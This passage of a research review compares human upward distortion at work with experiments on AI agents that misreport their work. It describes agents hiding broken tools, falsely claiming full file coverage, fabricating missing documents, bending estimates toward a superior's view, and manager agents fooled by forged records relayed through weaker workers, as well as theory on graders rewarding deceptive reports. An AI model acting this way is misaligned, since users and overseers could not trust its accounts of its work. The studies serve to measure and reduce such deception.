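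Superiors' openness may also affect how accurately subordinates report to them. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) describes a model that Fulk and Mani tested in 1986, in which three things influence upward distortion: how the superior communicates with subordinates, the stress of the subordinate's role, and the surrounding situation. How often the superior and subordinate communicated was most strongly linked to distortion. When superiors withheld information, subordinates withheld and distorted more in return. Repeated unreliable reports may also make a superior less forthcoming.

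Not every study supports the explanation based on trust. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a survey of senior civilian employees of the US Army, found no conclusive link between employees' inclination to distort bad news and the quality of their relationships with their superiors. It also found no conclusive link between that inclination and three personality traits, including tolerance of ambiguity.

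Both this survey and Hubbell's own study measured what people were inclined to do. Hubbell gave employees of four companies a hypothetical situation and asked how likely they were to use various messages, some honest and some deceptive. People may not know how they would act, or may not want to admit it. To measure distortion directly, a researcher would have to compare real reports with what the subordinates knew when they wrote them, and organisations seldom keep a record of that.

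### Reluctance without a boss

Ambition and fear of punishment cannot explain all of this, because people hesitate to give bad news even to strangers. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect in 1970, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other influences, such as the relationship between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Dibble and Levine (2010), in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, call the effect a robust finding but an ambiguous one, since people might be reluctant to share bad news, eager to share good news, or both.

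*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which people handled messages for strangers. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, some with good news for the addressee and some with bad. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They had no career at stake and could post the cards anonymously.

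People may be reluctant to give bad news more because they privately fear distressing the recipient than because they worry about how they will look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for somebody who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. If appearances were the main worry, bad news should have been easier to give by text message, but participants were equally reluctant in every channel.

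A fifth of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet at work partly to avoid upsetting or harming somebody else. One said nothing because speaking up would have made a predecessor who was about to retire look bad. Hierarchy probably adds to a reluctance people already have, so an employer that removed every penalty for reporting bad news should still expect some of it to arrive late or softened.

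### Layers of authority

The economists Sah and Stiglitz argued in 1986 that a middle manager can be less strict about which ideas to pass on when a superior will check them again, because the superior can still stop a bad idea but never sees a good one that the middle manager rejects. Psychologists expected extra layers to make people pass on less information, because people would have more superiors to fear and less influence over the result.

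In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) tested these predictions on the records of a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, any employee could submit an idea online. A middle manager judged whether it was relevant to the local business, the wider company, both or neither. Superiors reassessed ideas relevant to the wider company, while ideas relevant only locally stayed with the middle manager and colleagues of the same rank.

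Across 9,765 assessments, middle managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. This held after the researchers allowed for rough measures of the idea's quality, the middle manager's experience and the size of the unit, among other things. Steepness had no visible effect on how the same managers judged local ideas, which makes it less likely that the steeper units just had fussier managers or worse ideas.

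This evidence is weaker than the large number of assessments makes it look. Reitzig and Maciejovsky gave each business unit a single score for hierarchy, and the company had only three main units, so any other difference among them could have produced the result. Also, the employees were offering suggestions, which are easier to pass on than bad news.

Laboratory experiments let researchers vary the suspected causes separately. Participants became much less willing to pass ideas to their superiors when they believed their efforts had little effect on the outcome. Fear of negative feedback on their mistakes had only a small effect. Experiments may understate the effect of fear, since participants cannot lose their jobs, and fear was common in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues. But a quarter of those interviewees also said that speaking up would make no difference.

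Morrison, See and Pan similarly found that people who felt powerless were more likely to withhold suggestions and concerns, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They ran one laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that subordinates will also put less effort into looking for information when their findings rarely decide anything.

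Employees also notice which reports superiors reward. A research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that promotions went to "the ones who go along with the plan". In Prendergast's model, the same incentive produces yes-men. Other employees had learned to keep quiet by watching colleagues get into trouble. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that others at work knew about the problem and felt equally unable to raise it.

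A subordinate with no motive to distort a report can still lose information by condensing too much of it in too little time. Role stress in Fulk and Mani's model may include some of this time pressure, but it also covers other pressures. None of the studies described here isolates the effect of summarising, although it may be the most important cause of lost information for AI workers.

### What might get bad news through

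Researchers have much better evidence about why employees keep quiet than about what would get them to speak up. In the most encouraging result, from studies by Morrison, See and Pan, feeling powerless had a significantly smaller effect on silence among employees who thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. This result concerns how employees see their supervisors, so it doesn't show whether training supervisors to be more open changes what their staff report.

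A second idea is to let information bypass the boss. Milliken and colleagues suggest an ombudsman, an official outside the chain of command who would hear concerns in confidence, but they did not test one. Ideas that bypass the boss can still be screened by someone else, as happened in the online scheme that Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied. Employees could submit ideas without asking their boss, but a middle manager decided which ones went further. Middle managers judged about half of the ideas they assessed relevant to anything and passed on 65% of those, so superiors saw roughly a third. Many of the rest were no doubt poor, but nobody checked the ones judged irrelevant.

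Confidentiality should help most with the fear of retaliation, which 22.5% of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees mentioned, and the fear of being seen as a troublemaker, which 30% mentioned. It doesn't help people who think nobody will act on what they say. Anonymity also seems to have limits, because finders in the postcard experiment who could stay anonymous still held back bad news.

A superior can also inspect the work directly. This works whatever the subordinate's reason for keeping quiet, but none of these researchers tested it. In human organisations, it takes up the time that the superior was trying to save by delegating.

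Newer research is on a much larger scale. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, found 158 papers published in leading journals from 2014 to 2021. Some of the largest samples, however, are more useful for studying employees' welfare than the accuracy of what superiors hear. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, which pools 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and keeping quiet. Silence may contribute to burnout, or exhausted people may stop speaking up, but in either case the correlation can't be used to estimate how many of a superior's beliefs are wrong.

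### How far AI workers resemble employees

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, looked for upward deception, a concept from research on employees, in AI agents. They gave agents tasks that a broken tool or a missing file made impossible to do as instructed. The instructions put no explicit pressure on the agents to succeed and did not encourage them to lie. Agents often concealed the failure and gave a confident answer anyway. The superior in these experiments was a human user who saw only the final report, but a manager agent usually sees only the final report too.

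Similar behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work on another. The table lists the reasons that Milliken and colleagues recorded, along with the nearest equivalent for an AI worker that starts each task with a fresh context. The third column is an untested judgement about how such systems work.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of 40 interviewees | Nearest equivalent for an AI worker |
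|---|---|---|
| Inexperience or low rank | 32.5% | A brief that gives the worker a junior role |
| Fear of a bad reputation | 30% | None, unless the harness keeps a record of past reports |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% | A report format with no room for problems |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | None, for the same reason as reputation |
| Belief that speaking up is futile | 25% | Unclear |
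| Fear of punishment | 22.5% | Low scores for reports of failure during training |
| Concern for other people | 20% | A trained habit of being agreeable and reassuring |
| Poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% | None by default |

Most of the social reasons people have for not reporting problems to their superiors do not apply to worker agents. According to Milliken and colleagues, people fear a bad reputation because colleagues stop trusting a "troublemaker" and then stop cooperating, which makes the troublemaker's own work suffer. A worker agent that exists for one task has no later tasks that its manager could make harder, so it has nothing obvious to lose by reporting that it could not open a file.

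Training that rewards reports of success can teach a worker agent to withhold bad news, even without any fear. Employees keep quiet because of what they expect to happen if they speak up, so a supervisor can change their minds by being visibly open to bad news. A worker agent's habit comes from scores it received in training, which its current manager cannot change. The manager can ask for honesty in the brief, and models do respond to instructions, but Guo and colleagues found that prompts of this kind reduced the deception only a little. Rewarding honest reports of failure during training may have the effect on agents that an open supervisor has on employees.

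This argument assumes that the worker has no stake in what happens after the task. A misaligned worker might have one, for instance if it aims to stop its developers from discovering and correcting its goals. Its reason for concealing things would then be closer to an employee's.

Silence also works differently for employees and AI workers. Morrison defines "voice" as upward communication that is informal, discretionary and intended to bring about improvement, so an employee can stay silent by not sending an email. An AI worker has to return a report, so it stays silent by leaving something out of a report that may still look complete. This can make the omission harder to notice, since a manager that has received five seemingly complete reports sees no gap to ask about. Requesting specific items in advance helps, but only with problems that the manager has already thought of.

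AI workers are far easier to study than employees because the harness can record everything they do. Guo and colleagues use this in their definition of deception:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Here g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the transcript. The function Φ equals 1 if its input shows that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 if it shows failure. The inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the transcript shows failure, so it formally defines overclaiming. Applying it doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. Researchers who study employees can rarely use such a test, because they have the report but no transcript.

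The definition misses some steering. If a worker achieves its goal but doesn't report a security problem it noticed on the way, both sides of the inequality equal 1, so the inequality does not hold. A transcript also shows what the worker read, but not always what it noticed. The lines about the forty skipped tests will be in the transcript whether the worker overlooked them or chose to leave them out of its report.

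Several workers may be copies of the same model, which can make it more likely that all of them stay silent about a problem. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Five copies that always made the same choice would report it only 30% of the time. Real copies vary from run to run, so the true figure should fall in between. Employees are not fully independent either, since they learn from one another what is safe to say, and each may leave the reporting to somebody else.

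Overclaiming is also easier to detect when all the workers run on the same model. Suppose the model overclaims in 5% of its reports, and an auditor who never misses a case compares 60 randomly chosen reports with their transcripts. The auditor has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one overclaim. The 60 reports can come from 60 different workers, and what the auditor learns applies to every other worker doing similar tasks. An auditor who checked one report from each of 60 human employees would learn very little about any one of them.

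## Experiments on how truthfully AI workers report

In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared agents' final reports with their transcripts. In most of these experiments, a single agent reported to a human user, so the results are good evidence of how agents describe their own work but weaker evidence of how they describe it to another AI.

### Tasks that agents could not complete

Guo and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They counted a report as deceptive if it indicated success where the transcript showed failure. In one type of task, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but the researchers had disabled every tool that could open it. On average, the 11 models answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of these tasks, with rates ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

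In four other types of task, agents could hide that something was missing in different ways. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, agents answered anyway 76% of the time, without saying that the answer wasn't there. When a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder, they used it in 54% of tasks and presented its contents as the requested file's. When they had to download a document but had no download tool, they hid the failure in 72% of tasks. When the document did not exist, they hid this in 61% of tasks, and in 45% they wrote a document themselves and saved it in place of the missing one without saying they had made it up.

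Guo and colleagues also changed the instructions for three of the models. Dropping a required answer format, such as a choice between fixed options, lowered concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Asking only for the download, with no follow-up task, lowered it by 2.5 to 20 points. Explicitly telling the models to report problems also helped, but concealment rates were still 25% to 50%. These results suggest that workers are less likely to mention a failure when managers ask for uniform reports or put several steps in one brief, though managers have good reasons to do both.

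Newer models have replaced all 11, so these rates are not current. They also apply only to cases where something has already gone wrong. Progress was uneven even among these 11 models. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less deceptive, and it never hid that a document did not exist, but it hid the broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks.

### Tasks that agents could have completed

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on five long but feasible file reviews. In one, which is close to the release example, the agent examines 221 files of a payments service and recommends whether to release a new version. In the others, it audits the security of a billing service, reviews a company's computing infrastructure, checks 240 mathematical proofs, or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog. The files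 for each review fit into the context window of every proprietary model in the study, so those models didn't have to skip any for lack of room.

Eight proprietary models ran in their own makers' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Software counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its workers. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs were incomplete. A judge model then compared each report with the list of touched files. In the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap another 27.5% of the time, and admitted leaving files out only 19.6% of the time. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

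Every model misled in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but in different ways. Claude Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete runs and almost never stayed silent about the gap. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 10% and said nothing about the gap in 66%. A manager that looked for false statements could catch Claude Fable 5 but would mostly miss Grok 4.6, which usually misled by omission.

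A claim of full coverage is also weak evidence that an agent touched every file. Agents made the claim falsely in 409 runs and did touch every file in 366. Even if all 366 of those reports claimed full coverage, only 47% of the claims (366 of 775) would be true. This upper bound is 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 69% for Grok 4.6, whose claims are more reliable because it makes fewer of them.

Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, so they could also measure what the gaps cost.

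| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.4% (342 of 1,055) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% (273 of 650) |
| Incomplete, full coverage claimed | 58.2% (720 of 1,237) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% (367 of 478) |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew to look further. Agents that made a false claim missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, and their readers had no such warning. The raw percentages mix easy and hard reviews. Admissions were especially common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot, and this accounts for some of the 76.8%. Reading the evidence in full clearly mattered, since agents reported 83% of defects when they had done so and 2% otherwise.

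The experiment probably understates how much agents skipped. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and nearly a fifth of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the text. However, Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Five difficult reviews can show that current agents overclaim a lot under some realistic conditions, but a manager that assigns small, short jobs should expect less overclaiming.

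### When the reporting agent has workers of its own

Smyth and colleagues then ran the experiment most relevant to managers and workers. They ran six models, three from Anthropic's Claude 5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, 20 times on each review under two conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. The conditions differed in only one instruction. In half of the runs, the agent had to use workers for substantial parts of the review and combine their findings. In the other half, it had to do everything itself. All 600 agents in the first group created at least one worker, and none in the second group did.

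Delegation improved the reviews on all three measures for every model. On average, the share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The following counts come from the percentages that Smyth and colleagues give for each model.

| Outcome | Working alone (600 runs) | With workers (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
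| Incomplete, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete, full coverage claimed | 207 | 98 |

Managers with workers would therefore give users fewer misleading reviews, 183 instead of 276. But when their reviews were incomplete, they almost never said so. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% without workers to 93.8% with them. With workers, the share ranged from 83% for Claude Opus 5, which had only six incomplete reviews, to 100%. The increase occurred in the Claude models, while the GPT models were at or above 90% with or without workers. Managers with workers made fewer false claims of full coverage, but more often failed to mention that a review was incomplete.

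The comparison doesn't establish that delegation makes agents less honest. Workers completed 147 reviews that would otherwise have been left incomplete, and those may have been the ones with large, obvious gaps that an agent working alone would have admitted. The remaining gaps may be small and easy to overlook. Separating the two explanations would require comparing reviews with gaps of the same size.

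Smyth and colleagues pooled the files that the manager and its workers had read, and their judge saw only the final review. Their measurement therefore doesn't distinguish false claims that began with the manager from those that began with a worker. Suppose a manager asks a worker to read 50 files, the worker reads 45 and reports that it has finished, and the manager tells the user that the review is complete. The measurement counts one overclaim, but the false statement began with the worker, and the manager's own context may contain nothing to contradict it. The manager could also have received honest reports of gaps and left them out of its summary. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". How often this happened in the 600 runs is unknown, because the published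 results do not compare each worker's report with that worker's transcript.

### Pressure to succeed

None of the agents in the file reviews had a stated reason to exaggerate. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when they have one. It used 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. The neutral version gave routine instructions, and the other added one of four inducements: pressure (an editor warns that a missed deadline may lead to the agent's replacement), an incentive such as a better ranking, an opportunity (nobody will check the details), or a conflict between honesty and another goal. A judge model decided whether the agent had misrepresented facts it had been given, and agreed with the combined verdicts of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

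The table gives the average rate of deception for the nine models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the results of tool use | 9.8% (2.2–23.8%) | 51.3% (27.1–80.6%) |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% (1.6–22.2%) | 37.3% (10.7–68.1%) |
| Long projects in which facts change | 31.3% (1.5–58.3%) | 87.0% (47.8–99.6%) |

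The rate rose for every model in every kind of task, sometimes sharply even when the neutral rate was low. Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6% in the long projects. In the tool-use tasks, where Xu and colleagues compared the inducements, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest effect on seven. Opportunity also raised the rate in every model, which matters for managers because a brief can reveal that nobody will check the result. Workers usually cannot tell how little they are supervised, and these results suggest that it would be a mistake to tell them.

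When Xu and colleagues added inducements to the tool-use tasks one at a time, deception by Claude Opus 5 fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Apparently the heavy-handed versions looked suspicious enough to trigger the model's safety training. The experiment covered only one model and one order of inducements, but it implies that an ordinary-looking incentive in a brief could lead to more deception than a crude one.

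The neutral rates are much lower than those in the file reviews. GPT-5.6-sol misrepresented the results of tool use in 2.2% of neutral tasks, but it misled in 56 of its 59 incomplete file reviews. One likely reason is that DecepEval gives the agent the relevant fact directly, for example in a message that a file does not exist. A reviewing agent that skips 30 files gets no such message, so it has to keep track itself or go back and check. If so, a manager can trust a worker's report of a specific error more than its account of how much work it did.

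*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an AI worker under an AI manager. The worker carried out 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional startup. A manager agent assessed each attempt, gave feedback, and kept running scores for its trust in the worker and its satisfaction with the work. Events such as lost survey data or an investor's ultimatum interrupted the project. A separate auditor model then read the whole exchange and flagged deceptive steps. Deception rates for 11 models, all since superseded, ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early version of DeepSeek V3. In the two models the researchers examined more closely, deception rose as events became more pressing, although for GPT-4o it fell at the most extreme level.

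The manager placed less trust in the models that deceived more, though those models may also have done worse work, which would lower trust by itself. Its feedback did not always work. The manager repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify which round of documents it was citing, and the worker eventually claimed to have "internalized the requirements" while still citing incorrectly. The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive steps when it could read the whole history than when it saw only the step after each event, so a manager that judges each report separately would miss some of them.

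### When the superior has an opinion

Sycophantic reporting requires a different test, in which the evidence stays the same and only the superior's view changes. Most research on sycophancy looks at how models respond to a user who states a preference in conversation, as *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) points out. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested sycophancy in a professional setting. A model played a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate, for instance, how much a client should set aside for unpaid bills. In one case, the client's management had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, a message with no new evidence told it that the partner in charge considered the figure too high, or too low, and asked it to reconsider.

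Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning level, and the partner's message shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of them. On a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the audit team's expectation, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 51 points higher when the partner had called them too low than when the partner had called them too high. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was 13 points. Estimates from Opus and the GPT-6 models moved almost only in the cautious direction, toward setting aside more money. Those from Sonnet, Haiku and most of the open-weight models moved in whichever direction the partner wanted. A neutral request to confirm the estimate changed little in ten of the 12 combinations, so being asked twice does not explain the shift.

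When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus, and Sonnet never lowered it. But a reviewer from another firm had about as much influence as a colleague. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. A manager agent normally has no visible stake, so workers that follow this pattern would defer to it.

Models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure again from the case documents, and in most cases didn't mention the partner. Someone who read only the final explanation would mistake the partner's opinion for an independent finding, like the boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men. The motive is different, though. Ambition is one of the better-supported causes of distortion in employees, but the models gave way less when the partner's message hinted at a promotion, and sometimes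 reported the hint as a threat to their independence. Some of this effect may come from praise in the same sentence as the hint.

Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures changes in answers rather than errors. Giving way seems to cause errors on questions with checkable answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving way lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average.

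A manager is more likely to reveal its opinion in the brief, before the worker has started. Two studies of AI agents as data analysts seem to disagree here. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite beliefs about four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs reached different and often opposing conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. This gap between agents was close to zero in the first round, grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a result.

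Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also told agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, but this barely changed the agents' estimates or conclusions. Their results may differ from those of Miao and colleagues because the tasks differed. Miao and colleagues required a long search and then a single result, which gives a belief many chances to influence the choice, while Alizadeh and colleagues let agents plan their own analyses and looked at all the estimates together. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt, as Alizadeh and colleagues did.

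Alizadeh and colleagues tested a stronger prompt that told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. It mostly did this by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. An agent that follows such an order is more obedient than sycophantic, but the result matters for a manager that reads only conclusions, because it would have reached a different conclusion from the estimates.

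Reading the full report may not reveal the bias, either. A reviewer model found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports that Miao and colleagues collected, and most human experts approved 78% of a sample. Each analysis was defensible by itself, but the agent's choice among the 100 was biased, and a reader of the report could not see the other 99.

Both studies gave the belief to the agent itself, not to its superior. Apparently no published experiment has measured how a worker's report changes when an AI manager reveals the answer it expects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used an AI manager but varied the pressure, and Wang varied the superior's opinion but delivered it in a scripted message. Sycophancy toward users probably carries over to managers, because a worker gets its brief as text, much as it would get a user's request. Whether managers tend to write leading briefs is a separate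 and equally important question.

### Overclaiming and intent

Researchers use "deception" to mean quite different things. Smyth and colleagues avoid the word for their main measure, which checks only whether the agent did the work it reported. Guo and colleagues count a mismatch between the report and the transcript as deception, whatever the agent intended. DecepEval's definition requires behaviour aimed at a goal, but its judge model still has to assess this from what the agent wrote and did.

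Some false reports are hard to explain as innocent mistakes. Guo and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent's own search for a drug dose returned "None", and the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible justification. The failed result was in its context when it wrote the answer. Other false reports seem more like lapses of attention. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that it had checked the proof line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. A manager can also repeat a worker's false claim without intending to deceive.

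Both versions of each paired task in DecepEval contain the same facts, so lack of ability alone cannot explain why an incentive raises the rate of false reporting. The increase shows that false reporting responds to circumstances, but not that the model planned to create a false belief. An incentive could also make the model rush to finish or copy the style of a successful report. None of these experiments found a worker that misreported to protect a long-term aim of its own, but they were not designed to look for one.

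### Rewards from graders who see only the report

The most common explanation for overclaiming is that graders who cannot see the work reward reports of success. As tasks get longer, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a version of this explanation. They assume that the grader sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the agent on that belief. Let V be the true average value of an agent's work and S the average score. The score can be too high in some cases and too low in others, so

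S = V + O − U,

where O is the average overestimate and U the average underestimate. Now compare the agent that would get the highest possible score with the agent that would do the most valuable work, and suppose that neither is best by both standards. The high-scoring agent has a larger S and a smaller V, so its O − U must be larger. It must therefore have a larger O, a smaller U, or both.

Lang and colleagues call a larger O "deceptive inflation", in which the agent gains score because the grader overestimates it more. They call a smaller U "overjustification", in which the agent gives up some real value to prove how well it did. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

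The main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, an openly failed one −1, and a failed one with a hidden error −1.2, because the user will waste time looking for the fault. Not trying is worth 0. A grader who sees an empty log believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it did not try. The grader therefore scores the empty log at −1.2p, which is higher than the −1 for an open failure whenever p is below 0.83. A grader who believes that 30% of empty logs come from hidden failures scores each one at −0.36, and training on that score teaches the agent to hide its errors.

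The grader can remove this incentive only by treating silence as almost certain failure, which is close to Milgrom's extreme skepticism. But too much suspicion of silence creates the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the agent learns to produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the job. In small simulations, agents switched between honest and misleading behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

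The theorem covers only fully optimised agents and gives no estimate of how large the distortion will be. The gap also disappears if the grader knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that. Its most important limit for worker reports is that Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell the grader what they have done. In their model, an agent can hide an error message but cannot write "all tests passed". A written report gives an agent more ways to raise O, so the problem is unlikely to be milder when agents write reports, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

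According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The same mechanism could explain sycophantic reporting, because earlier research cited by Wang found that the preference data used to train assistants rewards agreement with the user. Guo and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is that agents treat a tool error as a minor line in a long record, because they were not trained to stop when one occurs.

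Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require a grader to be fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, then "finish the task" and "report that the task is finished" earned the same reward every time, and the model could have learned either. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long enough that finishing them took a lot of work. If so, letting graders read transcripts would not help by itself, because the training runs would contain no false reports to penalise. Developers would also need to train the model on longer and more tedious tasks.

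No one has yet published an experiment that settles whether models overclaim because their graders read only their reports. Smyth and colleagues state that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their study. Such an experiment would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with graders who read only the reports and one with graders who also read the transcripts, and then compare how often each copy overclaims on new work. A third copy, trained on a manager agent's approval instead of a human's, would show whether workers learn to slant their reports to win an AI manager's approval.

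## Experiments on a manager that reads evidence through one worker

A false report does harm only if the manager acts on it. Wang and Mannby tested how often a manager does so by comparing a strong manager's answers when it read a set of files itself with its answers when a worker read the files and reported back. Some forged records that almost never fooled the manager when it read them itself often fooled it when a weaker worker reported on them.

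### Forged records in a store of files

Wang and Mannby used 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that has two possible answers. In one passage, a person designs a treaty and somebody else with the same first name surveys a road. The question is who designed the treaty. A model can't know the invented facts from its training, and both names appear in the text, so it has to understand the passage to answer correctly.

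For each question, the researchers stored a genuine record of the fact among other files and added forged material that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could still get the answer right because the genuine record stayed in place. Most of the forgeries had two flaws: they were dated earlier than the record they were supposed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. That line is part of a record's provenance, meaning where it came from and what shows that it is authentic.

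In Claude Code, the manager ran on Opus 5 and the weaker worker on Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they ran on GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby forced the manager to delegate in Claude Code by removing its file tools. In Codex, they could only instruct it to delegate and then check each trial. They also built a simple harness in which they could control every part.

The table shows how many wrong answers the manager gave out of 180, unless it states another total. The difference between the two columns measures steering.

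| Harness | Forged material | Manager reads the files | Weaker worker reads them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Several kinds combined | 1 | 75 | +41 points |
| Claude Code | False commentary | 1 | 20 | +11 |
| Claude Code | False correction | 31 | 128 | +54 |
| Claude Code | False correction without the flaws | 175 | 173 | −1 |
| Codex | Several kinds combined | 99 | 122 | +13 |
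| Codex | False commentary | 0 | 44 | +24 |
| Codex | False correction | 172 | 180 | +4 |
| Codex | False correction without the flaws | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Codex | Repetition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers' own | Several kinds combined | 27 | 149 | +68 |
| Researchers' own | Repetition | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | +61 |

Two comparisons suggest that the weaker worker caused these errors. When the worker ran on a model as strong as the manager's, the manager was wrong in 0 of 180 trials with each of two forgeries in Claude Code, 1 of 180 in Codex and 11 of 540 in the researchers' own harness. When a weaker worker searched files with no forgery, the manager made no errors in Claude Code or Codex. In small tests with other kinds of documents (an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive), the manager was never wrong when it worked alone, but it was wrong in 8, 10 and 14 of 20 trials, respectively,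 when it relied on a weaker worker.

Wang and Mannby emphasise that managers reading for themselves made two errors in 1,080 trials, but this figure covers only four of the eleven rows. Over all eleven, managers were wrong in 686 of 2,340 direct readings, or 29%. The manager in Codex accepted the false correction 172 times when reading for itself, so a worker could add very few errors. Without the two flaws, the same forgery fooled both managers nearly every time. Delegation therefore added the most errors with forgeries that the manager would have caught and the worker did not.

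The forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records. When Wang and Mannby instead planted an instruction addressed to AI readers, it failed everywhere they tried it. Claude Code's warning header and scan therefore target a kind of attack that these models already resisted.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, which is roughly right for false commentary. Haiku 4.5 accepted false commentary 22 times when answering the questions alone, and the whole Claude Code system accepted it 20 times. The corresponding figures for Codex were 58 and 44. But when several kinds of forgery were combined, Haiku alone was wrong 136 times and the system 75 times, so the manager seems to have stopped many of the worker's errors.

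The system also often failed on different questions from the weaker model. In Codex, only 20 of the system's 44 errors were on questions that the weaker model had got wrong alone, compared with about 14 expected by chance. In Claude Code, the overlap was close to chance. Testing a cheap worker alone may therefore roughly indicate how often the system will fail, but it is a poor way to predict which questions the system will get wrong.

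### Where the warning got lost

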